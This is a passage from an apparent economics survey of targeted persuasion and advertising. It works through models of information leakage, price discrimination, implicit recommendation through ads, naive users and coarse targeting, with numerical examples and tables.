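A seller with such information can still lose its advantage if consumers share what they hear, but only if they are uncertain about the same thing. When a shoe fits some feet and not others, a friend's message reveals little about one's own fit. But suppose the product is good with probability 0.3, and a good product is worth 1 more to everyone than a bad one.

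Under the tailored plan, both types always get good news about a good product, so bad news sent to a sceptic proves that the product is bad. If keen consumers get good news whenever sceptics do, and also see the sceptics' messages, they buy only when the sceptics buy. Sales fall from 62.5 to 50 percent, the seller's revenue returns to 0.35 and keen consumers regain their 0.05. Letting sceptics see keen consumers' messages has no effect, since a sceptic with good news would only learn that keen consumers had received good news too.

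*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives an example with three buyers in which a single leak does far more damage. One buyer accepts any recommendation, one is moderately cautious and one is almost impossible to persuade. When the product is bad, the seller earns about 0.9 with the best private messages. If the most sceptical buyer's message leaks, the other two nearly always discover the truth and the seller earns about 0.002.

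The seller can protect itself by sometimes sending bad news about a good product, so that a leaked warning no longer proves the product is bad. In the example, the seller gives each buyer good or bad news at random when the product is good, and makes every combination of recommendations for a bad product a quarter as likely as before. The plan then works whichever single message leaks, but the seller earns only about 0.22 from a bad product.

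How quickly the seller's loss from this protection grows with the number of leaks depends on how sales interact. Where each extra sale is worth more to the seller the more it has already sold, the worst-case loss factor roughly doubles with each additional leaked message that a buyer might see. In some markets with n buyers, a number of leaks proportional to the logarithm of n is enough to make private messages no better than a public announcement. For a million buyers, the base-2 logarithm is only about 20. Where each extra sale is worth the same or less, as in the example with keen consumers and sceptics, the loss factor grows only in proportion to the number of leaks.

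These bounds assume the most damaging leaks, and random leaks can hurt the seller less. If one of the three buyers, chosen at random, broadcasts their message, the seller can give up on persuading the most sceptical buyer and always send that person bad news. Because that message never changes, it carries no information, and the seller keeps about two thirds of its original payoff from a bad product.

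*Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang, 2024) models a seller that gives its message to a few people, who pass it on if it persuades them. Some consumers are believers, who would buy without any information, and the rest are sceptics. A drug company would like sceptics to see its trial results and believers not to, since a bad result would put believers off. But if both groups are equally well connected, the message reaches both equally often and misses some people. A seller whose payoff is proportional to sales therefore does at least as well with a public announcement. This remains true if people tend to befriend like-minded people, because believers then see the message more often than sceptics do.

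Zhang finds that the network is better for the seller if sceptics are sufficiently better connected than believers. It can also be better for a risk-averse seller. With a public announcement, people who hear no good news know that the seller sent none, but in a network the news may not have reached them. The seller can therefore send good news more often without losing the believers who hear nothing, although each message reaches fewer people.

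## Adding control over information or over individual prices

When the price is fixed, a seller gains from tailoring its messages to different consumers. Targeting matters less if the seller can also charge each consumer a different price or control how much consumers learn before they buy. In the running example, either power makes it best for the seller to raise every consumer's valuation by the same amount.

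### Shifting and rotating demand

*On the Simple Economics of Advertising, Marketing, and Product Design* (Johnson and Myatt, 2006) distinguishes advertising that shifts the demand curve from advertising that rotates it. Hype makes everyone want the product more, which shifts the curve outward. Information helps people discover whether the product suits them, so some become willing to pay more and others less. Demand then rises at high prices and falls at low ones, which rotates the curve. Dai and Koh point out that targeted persuasion changes both the position and the shape of the curve.

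In many of the settings that Johnson and Myatt study, profit is high when valuations are either very similar or very different, and lower in between. A seller facing similar consumers can serve almost all of them at a price near the average valuation. If valuations differ widely, it can charge a high price to a few enthusiasts.

*Supplying Information to Facilitate Price Discrimination* (Lewis and Sappington, 1994) had already described the trade-off behind this pattern. When buyers are better informed, the seller can charge enthusiasts more, but buyers keep some of the gains because the seller can't see what each of them has learned. In various settings, the seller does best by providing either all the information it can or none.

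Suppose a product costs 0.3 to make, and consumers know only that their valuations are evenly spread between 0 and 1. If they learn nothing more, each will pay up to 0.5, and the seller earns 0.2 per consumer. If they learn just enough to spread their estimates evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the best price is still 0.5, but only half of them buy and profit falls to 0.1. With full information, the seller charges 0.65 to the 35 percent who will pay it and earns 0.1225. The seller does best here when consumers learn nothing, but full information would be more profitable than none if the product cost more than about 0.41 to make.

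### Revealing nothing and persuading everyone

In the running example, where production is free, the seller earns 0.5 by revealing nothing and 0.25 if consumers know their valuations. Dai and Koh's Proposition 5 adds persuasion. The designer first chooses, at no cost, what consumers learn about how well the product suits them, and then pays to raise the resulting estimates. The cost depends only on how far each estimate moves.

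The seller's best plan is to reveal nothing and raise everyone's estimate by the same amount, stopping when a further increase would cost as much as it adds to the price. In the running example, the best lift is 0.25, the same as for a buyer on the ex-post measure. Every consumer will then pay 0.75, so the seller charges that price, spends 0.125 per consumer on advertising and makes a net profit of 0.625. The product is worth 0.5 to consumers on average, so ex-ante consumer surplus is −0.25.

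No other plan can earn more. A consumer never pays more than their final valuation, and that valuation minus the advertising cost is at most their original valuation plus 0.125. Original valuations average 0.5, so the average profit per consumer is at most 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625.

So the seller has no use for targeting once it can keep consumers from learning their valuations, because they all have the same estimate and the seller only needs to know the average. Withholding information also has much of the same effect as targeted persuasion. Either one alone roughly doubles the profit of 0.25, to 0.500 for withholding and 0.498 for targeted persuasion. These two profits are nearly equal by coincidence. If persuasion were five times as expensive, targeted persuasion alone would earn only 0.339, while withholding would still earn 0.5.

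If production is expensive enough, the seller earns more by revealing a little information. With a production cost of 0.425, selling to anyone whose original valuation is below 0.3 loses money even after the most profitable amount of persuasion. The seller therefore tells consumers only whether their valuation is above 0.3. It then charges 0.9 and persuades the 70 percent above that level uniformly, raising each buyer's estimate by 0.25. It earns 0.245, compared with 0.2 if it reveals nothing and sells to everyone.

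A more serious limit is that consumers learn from sources the seller doesn't control, such as independent reviews. Suppose reviews tell each consumer whether their valuation is above or below 0.5, and the seller adds no information of its own. Then half of consumers estimate their valuation at 0.75 and half at 0.25. The best uniform campaign earns 0.406, whereas a targeted campaign that raises only the lower half's willingness to pay, to a price of 0.75, earns 0.5. Targeting regains its value because consumers again differ in what they are willing to pay.

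Tailored information can also help a seller that sets its own price. In the earlier market of keen consumers and sceptics, the seller's best common policy is to reveal nothing, charge 0.4 and sell to everyone. If it can tell the types apart, it charges 0.6, tells keen consumers nothing and gives sceptics good news that is right half the time. All the keen consumers and 60 percent of the sceptics buy, so revenue rises from 0.4 to 0.48. Consumers lose the surplus of 0.1 they had under the common policy.

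This works only if the seller can recognize the types. In *Optimal Discriminatory Disclosure*, Guo, Li and Shi (2019) study buyers who start with different information about their valuations. They find that if the seller can't vary its price, offering different signals to different types brings in no more revenue than using the best single disclosure policy for everyone.

### Charging each consumer a different price

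When valuations are fixed, a fully informed seller can charge each buyer the most they will pay and take all the gains from trade, as *Profiling and Holdup Risk* explains. In the running example this earns 0.5, the same as the seller earns by withholding information. If the seller can also persuade, it raises each valuation by 0.25 and charges the final valuation, so a consumer who started at 0.3 pays 0.55 and one who started at 0.8 pays 1.05. Net profit is again 0.625, because the same limit applies.

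| Seller's powers | Price | Advertising cost | Net profit | Ex-ante consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single price | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Single price, uniform persuasion | 0.571 | 0.041 | 0.286 | 0.082 |
| Single price, targeted persuasion | 0.820 | 0.175 | 0.498 | −0.189 |
| Single price, withholding information | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Single price, withholding and persuasion | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.250 |
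| Individual prices | original valuation | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Individual prices and persuasion | original valuation + 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.250 |

Although the last two combinations give the same totals, they affect individual consumers differently. With individual prices, every consumer loses 0.25. When the seller withholds information, a consumer with an original valuation of 0.9 gains 0.15 and one with a valuation of 0.1 loses 0.65. Of the two, only individual prices require the seller to know every valuation.

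Total gains from trade are 0.5 in both cases, or 0.375 after advertising cost. That is more than the 0.309 left by targeted persuasion at a single price, because everyone gets the product and no consumer needs a very large lift, but consumers are worse off.

The best lift is uniform in this example because everyone is equally easy to persuade. If the cost factor were instead 1 for half of consumers and 3 for the rest, a seller with individual prices would raise the first group by 0.5 and the second by 0.17, for a profit of 0.667 rather than the 0.625 from a uniform lift. Targeting would still raise profit, but it would depend on how easily people are persuaded and no longer on how much they value the product.

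Individual prices also remove the main benefit that targeted persuasion could bring consumers, a lower price for everyone else. When each consumer pays their own final valuation, persuading one person does not lower the price for anyone else. On the ex-ante measure, a designer working for consumers would not advertise at all.

### Information that lowers the price

If the seller has to charge a single price, even limited information can help consumers. In the running example, the price is 0.5 whether consumers know their valuations exactly or not at all. If they learn only whether their valuation is above 0.618, the 38 percent above it estimate their valuation at 0.809, and the rest at 0.309. The seller then earns 0.309 whether it sells to everyone at 0.309 or only to the top group at 0.809. If it picks the lower price, consumer surplus is 0.191, compared with 0.125 under full information.

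Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, identify the information that benefits buyers most. In this market, that information lowers the price to about 0.204, and buyers get about 0.3 and the seller about 0.2. Consumers' estimates range from 0.204 to 0.87, and at any price p in that range the share willing to buy is 0.204/p, so the seller earns 0.204 at each of these prices. Everybody buys at the lowest one. The price can't fall further because that would require estimates more widely spread than the true valuations, which information cannot produce.

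All consumers buy regardless of what they learn, so the information does not help anyone make a better purchase. About a fifth of consumers pay more than the product is worth to them, by 0.1 on average. Unlike the persuaded buyers in Dai and Koh's plan for consumers, they have correct beliefs on average. But the plan depends on them not finding out more.

Dai and Koh prove that adding persuasion to this information does not help consumers on the ex-ante measure. The gains from trade can't exceed 0.5, the average valuation. If persuasion only raises valuations, the seller earns at least as much as it could with the information alone, which is never less than 0.204. Consumers can therefore get at most 0.296, and Roesler and Szentes's plan gives them that without any advertising cost. When consumers are fully informed, targeted persuasion gets them only 0.248, because the seller must receive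 at least 0.25.

This depends on persuasion only being able to raise consumers' valuations. Dai and Koh show that a designer who could also lower them, for instance by making an alternative more attractive, could give consumers more ex-ante surplus than information alone.

If advertising adds real enjoyment, persuasion is useful even when it can only raise valuations. Under Roesler and Szentes's plan, about 23 percent of consumers share the top estimate of 0.87. The designer can raise most of these consumers' valuations by the full 0.25 and the rest by less, so that the seller still earns no more than 0.204 at any higher price. This increases ex-post consumer surplus, net of advertising cost, from 0.296 to about 0.323. The designer has to treat people with identical estimates differently because raising all their valuations by 0.25 would lead the seller to charge 1.12. The best joint plan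 must do better than 0.323, since persuasion with fully informed consumers already reaches 0.327.

These comparisons favour information because the models make it free and give the designer full control over it. If consumers already know their valuations, information can't lower the price, and persuasion is the only tool left. Small costs of learning can also matter. In *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021), the buyer can privately purchase any signal about their valuation. When learning is free, there can be several equilibria, which the buyer and seller rank in the same order. As the cost of learning shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the equilibrium that is worst for both.

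### When the seller learns about groups

Roesler and Szentes limit what buyers know about their own valuations. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) instead assume that buyers know their valuations and the seller learns something about those valuations, which lets it divide the market into groups and charge each group a different price. Depending on how the market is divided, any split of the gains from trade is possible as long as consumers don't lose overall, the seller earns at least its single-price profit and the total doesn't exceed the maximum possible gains. In the running example, consumers can get up to 0.25 this way, compared with 0.125 at a single price and nothing when the seller knows every valuation.

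The earlier market in which 30 percent of consumers value a product at 1 and the rest at 0.25 shows how this works. At a single price, the seller charges 1, earns 0.30 and leaves consumers nothing. If all the consumers with low valuations are instead grouped with enough of the others to make up a quarter of the group, charging that group 0.25 earns as much as charging it 1, so the seller can choose the lower price. The remaining 7 percent of consumers pay 1. The seller still earns 0.30, and consumers gain 0.175.

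Targeted persuasion achieved the same consumer surplus in this market, but only by getting consumers with low valuations to overpay by 0.05 each. Coarse price discrimination can therefore replace persuasion as a way to raise total consumer surplus, but under perfect price discrimination neither can raise it.

### Several versions of a product

A seller that can't charge individual prices may still offer several versions of a product and let buyers choose among them. *Screening with Persuasion* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) studies such a seller with digital markets in mind, where the law may restrict personal prices and buyers can search for better ones under another identity. The seller offers everyone the same menu of qualities and prices but controls what buyers learn about how much they value quality.

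A seller without control over what buyers learn may offer a continuous range of qualities. When the seller has this control, the best menu always has a finite number of items, and buyers learn only enough to choose among them. If the seller groups together buyers with almost the same value and sells them all one version, it loses very little because the version suits all of them nearly as well. But it no longer has to give every buyer with a higher value a discount to keep them from choosing a slightly lower version. For small enough groups, this saving is always larger than the loss.

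A seller that controls buyers' information sometimes needs only one version of its product. Suppose buyers' values per unit of quality are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and an item of quality q costs q²/2 to make. If buyers know their values, the usual range of versions earns the seller a profit of 0.083 and leaves buyers a surplus of 0.042. If the seller controls what they know, it does best by offering a single item of quality 2/3 at a price of 0.444 and telling each buyer only whether their value is above 1/3. Its profit rises to 0.148 and buyers' surplus falls to zero. The seller may send each person a separate recommendation, but there are only two possible messages, and everyone who buys gets the same item.

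The result changes when versions suit different tastes and none is better overall, as with films on a streaming service. If everyone values their ideal version equally, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris explain, the seller should reveal preferences completely, match each person with that version and charge everyone the same price. The seller again takes all the gains, but now by helping people find what they want. Hiding from buyers how much they value a product can help the seller by making them willing to pay the same price, but hiding which product they would like only makes it harder to sell them the right one.

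## Consumers who know they are being targeted

When consumers know that a seller uses personal data to decide who sees an ad, receiving the ad suggests to them that the product is a good match. In a 2016 laboratory study by Summers and colleagues, people were more inclined to buy when they believed that an ad reflected their browsing history than when they believed it did not.

The seller has a reason to abuse this inference. If people buy because the seller targeted them, the seller can sell more by targeting more people, including some who will not like the product. In models of Bayesian persuasion, the seller avoids this temptation by committing to a rule in advance. But most consumers see only the ad and have to guess how selective the seller was.

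### An ad as a recommendation

*Targeted Advertising as Implicit Recommendation* (Ning, Shin and Yu, 2025) studies how far consumers can trust targeted ads. A 2022 draft, *Targeted Advertising as an Implicit Recommendation and Personal Data Opt-Out*, gives the full model. A product is worth 1 to the share µ of consumers it suits and nothing to everyone else. The seller's algorithm predicts whether the product suits each consumer, and is right with probability α. The seller then decides whether to send that consumer an ad, at a cost of k. Only consumers who see an ad can buy. They form their own impression of the product, which is right with probability β, and decide whether to buy at price p.

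Suppose that the product suits 30 percent of consumers, the price is 0.6, an ad costs 0.2, the algorithm is always right and consumers' own impressions are uninformative (β = 1/2). If only well-matched people received ads, every recipient would buy. But then an ad to anyone else would also earn the seller 0.4, so it would advertise to everybody. Receiving an ad would no longer indicate a good match, and nobody would pay 0.6 for a product with a 30 percent chance of suiting them.

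In equilibrium, the seller sends ads to badly matched people two sevenths as often as to well-matched ones. The product then suits 60 percent of recipients, so they are indifferent between buying and not buying at a price of 0.6. They buy one time in three, so an ad brings in 0.2 on average. This equals the cost of the ad, so the seller makes no profit. A seller that could commit to the same mix of recipients would sell to all of them and earn 0.2 per consumer.

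More accurate prediction does not raise the share of ads that reach good matches. As long as ads can persuade anyone at this price, that share stays at 60 percent, because the seller uses any gain in accuracy to send more ads to people it expects to be bad matches. When the algorithm is 80 percent accurate, the seller sends them ads 4 percent as often as it does to predicted good matches. That figure rises to 18 percent at 90 percent accuracy and 29 percent when prediction is perfect.

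### Better prediction at a fixed price

Consumers' own impressions restrain the seller, since badly matched people are less likely to form a favourable one and buy. The main equilibria are as follows:

- **Ads to everyone.** This happens if k < p × Pr(favourable impression | predicted bad match), so that an ad pays even when only people with favourable impressions buy, and if a favourable impression alone justifies the price.
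- **Ads only to predicted good matches.** An ad must pay for itself with them but not with predicted bad matches, and people with unfavourable impressions must refuse to buy even if they trust the ad.
- **Ads to all predicted good matches and some bad ones.** This happens if people with unfavourable impressions would buy when they fully trusted the ad, and if advertising to bad matches would not pay without those sales. In equilibrium, such people buy only sometimes.
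- **The same mix with more cautious buyers.** If ads are cheap and a favourable impression alone does not justify the price, even people with favourable impressions buy only sometimes, and nobody else buys.

The seller does not advertise if ads cost too much or no ad could justify the price. The table uses the numbers from the example, but with consumers' own impressions 80 percent accurate.

| Accuracy of the algorithm (α) | Who receives ads | Consumer surplus |
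|---|---|---|
| 50% | Everyone | 0.012 |
| 80% | Predicted good matches only | 0.060 |
| 95% | Predicted good matches and 2% of predicted bad ones | 0.086 |
| 100% | Good matches and 7% of bad ones | 0.090 |

The seller is most selective when its algorithm is accurate, but not above about 93 percent. Above that level, an ad from a fully selective seller would convince even people with unfavourable impressions. The seller would then be tempted to advertise to everyone, so some bad matches have to receive ads to limit how much consumers trust the ads.

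When prediction is perfect, a third of the badly matched people who receive an ad buy the product, and the seller knew that it would not suit them. Consumers still gain overall, because most ads now reach people who want the product and would not otherwise have heard of it. Consumer surplus in this case is

µ(1 − p)(2β − 1)/β,

which is positive whenever consumers' own impressions are informative and the price is below 1. The draft also requires the product to suit enough people, but its proof counts losses for badly matched consumers who never receive an ad. Without that slip, the extra condition is unnecessary.

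### When the seller sets the price

A seller that can choose its price can make better use of consumers' trust by charging more. In the same example, with perfect prediction, its best price approaches 1. At that price, consumers wouldn't buy if even a few of the ad's recipients were bad matches, so the seller advertises only to people whom the product suits. They pay its full value, and consumer surplus falls from 0.09 to zero, which eliminates everything consumers gained from targeting at a fixed price.

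Consumers usually keep no surplus when prediction is perfect. The exception is when ads are cheap and consumers' own impressions are unreliable. The seller then advertises to everyone at a price low enough to attract even people with unfavourable impressions, so those with more favourable impressions keep some surplus.

In the draft, Ning and colleagues concluded that a seller with perfect prediction stops misleading consumers once it can choose its price. In the published article, they instead conclude that targeting becomes more precise but some mistargeting persists. The draft's equations also allow for some mistargeting. If consumers' impressions are only 60 percent accurate, every price from 0.5 up to almost 1 is equally profitable for the seller. At a price close to 1, the seller advertises to almost none of the people it knows the product does not suit, but at 0.5 it advertises to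 64 percent of them. Consumer surplus is zero at either price.

### Opting out of data collection

Consumers who withhold their data reduce the algorithm's accuracy to that of a coin toss. At a fixed price, they have no reason to do so. Without the data, the seller either advertises to everyone, which leads to more bad purchases, or stops advertising, so consumers miss products that suit them. In the table above, withholding data would reduce consumer surplus from 0.090 to 0.012.

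When the seller sets the price, opting out can protect consumers. Suppose again that impressions are 60 percent accurate and an ad costs 0.2. With data, the seller earns 0.03 per consumer and consumers get nothing. Without data, it does best by selling to everyone at 0.222, the most that someone with an unfavourable impression will pay. The seller then earns 0.022 and consumers get 0.078, so consumers gain much more from opting out than the seller loses.

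But this happens only within a narrow range of advertising costs, between about 0.193 and 0.222 in this example. If ads cost less, the seller charges 0.222 and advertises to everyone even when it has the data. If ads cost more, it does not advertise to people who opt out. Better impressions can also remove the reason to opt out. Once they are more than about 64 percent accurate, a seller without data charges a price that only people with favourable impressions will pay, and leaves them no surplus either.

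Ning and colleagues also assume that people who opt out see a different price from those who don't. If the seller had to charge everyone the same price, one person's decision would not noticeably change it, and that person would lose useful ads without any benefit. Opting out would then help only if many people did it together. The published article compares rules that allow data collection unless people object with rules that require permission first, and finds that the default affects both the seller's targeting and consumer welfare.

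### Choosing which fact to show

Data can also help a seller decide what to show each person. On Facebook, ski resorts advertise family activities to married users with children, and snowboarding and parties to younger users. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2022) model this choice in *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, using a product whose value to a consumer is the sum of what its two attributes are worth to that person. An ad has room for only one attribute and must describe it truthfully. A seller without personal data picks one at random, while a seller with data picks the one the consumer will like more.

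Wary consumers understand this choice, but unwary ones assume the seller picked at random. Suppose each attribute is worth between 0 and 1 to a consumer, with all values equally likely. A wary consumer who values the advertised attribute at 0.8 realizes the other is worth less, 0.4 on average, and values the product at 1.2. An unwary consumer who also values the advertised attribute at 0.8 assumes the other is worth 0.5 on average, and values the product at 1.3.

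| | Random attribute | Best attribute, wary consumers | Best attribute, unwary consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who buy at a price of 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Consumer surplus at 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.432 | 0.405 |
| Share who buy at a price of 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Consumer surplus at 1.2 | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.045 |

Wary consumers gain at both prices because they know the other attribute can be no better than the best one, so they learn more from seeing the best attribute than from seeing a random one. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that wary consumers benefit in this way for a broad class of distributions.

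The seller does not always benefit from targeting. At a price of 0.6, most people would buy without much information, and wary consumers take a mediocre best attribute as a bad sign. The seller would sell more if it could promise to choose at random which attribute to show. But consumers cannot see whether it has looked at their data, and if they believed the promise, the seller would gain by breaking it. A rule requiring consent before collecting data can make the promise credible, because consumers know that a seller that never asks for consent has no data. Such a rule, though meant to protect consumers, would raise sales from 84 to 90 percent and reduce consumer surplus from 0.432 to 0.405.

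Unwary consumers make more purchases they regret, but they also miss fewer good ones. In the table these effects cancel. If each attribute is instead worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, unwary consumers gain from selective ads at prices between 0.5 and 1, because one good attribute is enough to justify buying and the ad shows it if there is one. At prices between 1 and 1.5 they lose, because the product is worth buying only if both attributes are good, and when only one is, the ad leaves out the bad one.

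Competition matters much more when sellers can set a separate price for each consumer. The next table returns to evenly spread attributes and assumes that production is free and that each seller knows how much the consumer values every product. A single seller charges the full value the consumer places on its product. With several sellers, the one whose product the consumer values most can charge only the difference between that value and the value the consumer places on their second choice.

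| Number of sellers | Consumer surplus, random attribute | Best attribute, wary consumers | Best attribute, unwary consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.167 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.933 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.029 | 1.114 |

A single seller charges unwary consumers 1.17 on average for a product worth 1. With two sellers, selective ads harm wary consumers by making the products seem more different, which weakens price competition. With three sellers, the second-best offer is usually close enough to the best to limit the price, and wary consumers benefit from their better information.

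Unwary consumers do best when sellers compete. They overestimate every product but still rank the products correctly and choose the same one a wary consumer would. They also see smaller differences between products, so the winning seller has to charge them a third less.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that consent rules help when competition is weak or lopsided, when consumers are unwary and when sellers can set individual prices. In other cases, the rules can leave consumers worse off.

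### Users who trust ads too much

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) also studies people who misread targeted ads, but is less optimistic about competition. In its model, a platform offers entertainment and shows ads for a product that suits some users and not others. Each ad gives the user a good or bad impression of the product. Sophisticated users know how often an ad gives a good impression of a product that does not suit them, but naive users underestimate this.

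In one of their examples, the product suits half of users. The ad makes a good impression on 70 percent of those users and 30 percent of the others, but naive users think it never makes a good impression on people the product does not suit. After a good impression, sophisticated users think there is a 70 percent chance that the product suits them, while naive users are certain it does. After a bad impression, sophisticated users put the chance at 30 percent and naive users put it at 23 percent. If everyone sees the ad, the average estimate stays at 50 percent among sophisticated users but rises to 62 percent among naive users.

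In this model, the quantity people buy rises in proportion to their belief, so ads help sophisticated users buy more wisely but do not change their total purchases. The seller therefore pays only for ads that reach naive users. The platform increases the number of ads until naive users are just willing to join. Naive users tolerate a lot of advertising because they overestimate how useful it is, and they would choose more of it than sophisticated users would.

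If naive users misunderstand the ads badly enough, the platform funds itself through advertising and everyone is worse off than if it did not exist. Naive users buy too much, which leads the seller to raise its price. Sophisticated users either pay for an ad-free subscription or stay off the platform, but they face the higher product price too. If all users understood the ads, the platform would charge a subscription and show no ads, and users would be as well off as they would be without the platform.

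A large number of sophisticated users can protect naive ones, because a platform that has to choose between subscriptions and advertising loses its sophisticated users if it chooses advertising. A platform that can offer both doesn't have to lose its sophisticated users, so it is more willing to show ads to naive ones.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between sellers does not remove the harm. Two sellers with identical products would normally undercut each other until neither made a profit. But if the sellers' ads give users different impressions, some users prefer one product and some the other, so both sellers can charge more. Hoffmann and colleagues instead start with products that really do suit different people, so competing exaggerations can cancel out while consumers still learn which product they prefer.

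Acemoglu and colleagues find that heavy advertising is less likely when naive users can learn from experience. The speed of learning also matters in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025), which models "glossy" products that at first seem better than they are. The platform can spot the gloss before the current user does because it has seen how similar users reacted.

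The platform can use the same data to identify which products are good, so users benefit if the gloss wears off too quickly for deception to be profitable. If the gloss lasts, a wider range of products can increase the harm, because the platform has more glossy, low-quality ones to choose from. In Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, Makhdoumi is quoted giving the mechanisms behind impulse buying as an example of what platforms can predict and use for gain.

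### Consumers who can investigate

Consumers can protect themselves by checking a product before they buy. *Sparking Curiosity or Tipping the Scales* (Matveenko and Starkov, 2023) shows that this changes whom the seller targets. In the paper's example, the price is fixed and a consumer initially thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the product is good. Net of the price, a good product is worth w to the consumer and a bad one w − 1, where w depends on how well the product matches their tastes. The seller has favourable evidence that is right 80 percent of the time. Showing it in an ad raises the consumer's belief to two in three. The consumer can also pay 0.1 to find out for certain whether the product is good.

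| Match with tastes (w) | Without the ad | With the ad | Increase in expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Ignores the product | Ignores the product | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.3 | Ignores the product | Investigates | 2/3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Investigates | Investigates | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | Investigates | Buys without checking | 1/3 |
| Above 0.85 | Buys without checking | Buys without checking | 0 |

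If consumers could not investigate the product, the ad would win over exactly those with w between 1/3 and 2/3, the people closest to indifference. When consumers can investigate, the seller has no reason to advertise to this group, because they will check the product whatever the ad shows. It instead advertises to doubtful consumers to make them curious, and to keen consumers to stop them from checking. In Dai and Koh's model, the seller always targets people who value the product at just below its price, but there an ad changes valuations directly and leaves consumers nothing to investigate.

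Matveenko and Starkov prove that the seller also targets the two groups when consumers can choose how thoroughly to investigate, unless the ad is strong enough to make someone who would have ignored the product buy it without investigating. In that case, the seller targets a single group. A seller confident in its product mainly wants doubtful people to investigate it, while a seller with doubts mainly wants keen people to buy before they investigate.

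At a fixed price, these ads help consumers on average because they contain real evidence. Even a keen consumer who buys without checking usually makes a sensible decision. With w = 0.8 and favourable evidence, buying immediately gives an expected surplus of 0.467, compared with 0.433 from paying to check first.

People who expect an ad can also learn from not receiving one, since the seller advertises only when its evidence is favourable. This hurts the seller when its evidence is bad, and the seller would do better on average if consumers expected fewer ads. If it could commit in advance to revealing its evidence, good or bad, it would do so only for some doubtful consumers, because keen ones would mostly buy anyway and bad news could only put them off. Matveenko and Starkov find that ads still help consumers on average even if they infer nothing from not receiving one, but warn that this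 may change if the seller can adjust its price.

### What each result assumes about consumers

Each result depends on an assumption about what consumers understand or can find out. The table shows what happens if that assumption fails.

| Model | Assumption about consumers | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | They correctly judge how selective the seller is | If they believed that only good matches received ads, the seller would advertise to everyone; in the fixed-price example, consumers would lose 0.3 on average |
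| Hoffmann and colleagues, wary consumers | They know that the ad shows the best attribute | A single seller with individual prices charges them more than the product is worth |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, ad-funded platforms | Some underestimate how often ads mislead | The platform shows no ads and leaves users as well off as without it |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, glossy products | They are slow to discover a product's true quality | The platform's knowledge benefits them |
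| Matveenko and Starkov | They can check the product at a modest cost | The seller targets undecided consumers instead |

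## When targeting is nearly but not fully precise

Dai and Koh prove that the targeted plans that raise the price to 0.82 or lower it to 0.266 are best when the designer makes no errors. They also suggest that real advertising approaches this case as it becomes more precise, but that is an interpretation. They do not prove that slightly imprecise advertising leads to nearly the same outcomes, and the summary of the EC'26 version on Dai's web page mentions no such result.

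In the running example, a designer with slightly imprecise advertising can achieve almost the same result as with precise advertising, but only by changing the plan. Following the original plan exactly can be worse than not advertising at all.

Advertising can be imprecise in three ways. The designer may have to treat a group of similar consumers alike, may misjudge what a consumer was originally willing to pay, or may raise a valuation by more or less than intended.

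### Targeting groups instead of individuals

Dai and Koh's model of regulation includes coarse targeting, in which the seller must raise the valuation of everyone in a group by the same amount. They do not calculate how much this costs the seller, but the answer is simple in the running example. Suppose the seller divides consumers by valuation into groups of equal width, then chooses a price and a separate lift for each group.

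With two groups, the best price is still 4/7, as in the uniform campaign. The seller raises willingness to pay by 0.071 in the upper half, just enough for everyone there to buy, and by 0.286 in the lower half. It sells to 71 percent of the market instead of 57 percent, and its net profit rises from 0.286 to 0.321.

| Number of groups | Price | Share who buy | Net profit | Share of the full gain from targeting | Ex-ante consumer surplus |
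|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 14% | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.714 | 0.321 | 29% | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.733 | 0.800 | 0.421 | 69% | −0.107 |
| 10 | 0.783 | 0.800 | 0.458 | 84% | −0.147 |
| 20 | 0.808 | 0.800 | 0.478 | 92% | −0.166 |
| 100 | 0.815 | 0.820 | 0.494 | 98% | −0.185 |
| Perfect targeting | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.498 | 100% | −0.189 |

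With five or more groups, the seller either raises a group far enough for its lowest member to buy or leaves the whole group alone. With ten groups, it persuades everyone between 0.2 and 0.8. The group that starts at 0.2 needs a lift of 0.583, which takes its lowest member exactly to the price and its highest member almost 0.1 above it. Persuaded consumers end up 0.05 above the price on average, an excess the seller pays for but gains nothing from.

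The loss from this waste roughly halves when the number of groups doubles. With n groups, each is 1/n wide, so the average overshoot is 1/(2n). Raising all persuaded consumers slightly further costs the size of the increase times the sum of their marginal costs. At the seller's best price, that sum equals the share of consumers who buy, 0.82, so the loss is roughly 0.82/(2n), or 0.41/n. The actual losses are 0.076 with five groups, 0.039 with ten and 0.020 with twenty.

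The seller can do better by dividing only the range of people it persuades, since it doesn't need to distinguish among the rest. If it splits that range into ten equal groups, it earns 0.474 and captures 90 percent of the full gain.

Firms may need far fewer groups for other kinds of personalization. *Coarse Personalization* (2022) uses data on a company's discounts to estimate the profit from matching promotions to customers. Full personalization would require 2,206 different promotions, but three would bring in about 99 percent of the expected extra profit, and five would bring in more than 99.5 percent. Many of the best discounts were close together, between one and two dollars.

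Another likely reason is that a discount slightly above or below a customer's best one makes little difference to expected profit. When small errors in either direction matter this little, doubling the number of groups cuts the loss to about a quarter. In Dai and Koh's model, by contrast, a consumer whose willingness to pay is raised to just below the price doesn't buy, so the seller has to err on the high side, which reduces profit.

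### When persuasion misses its aim

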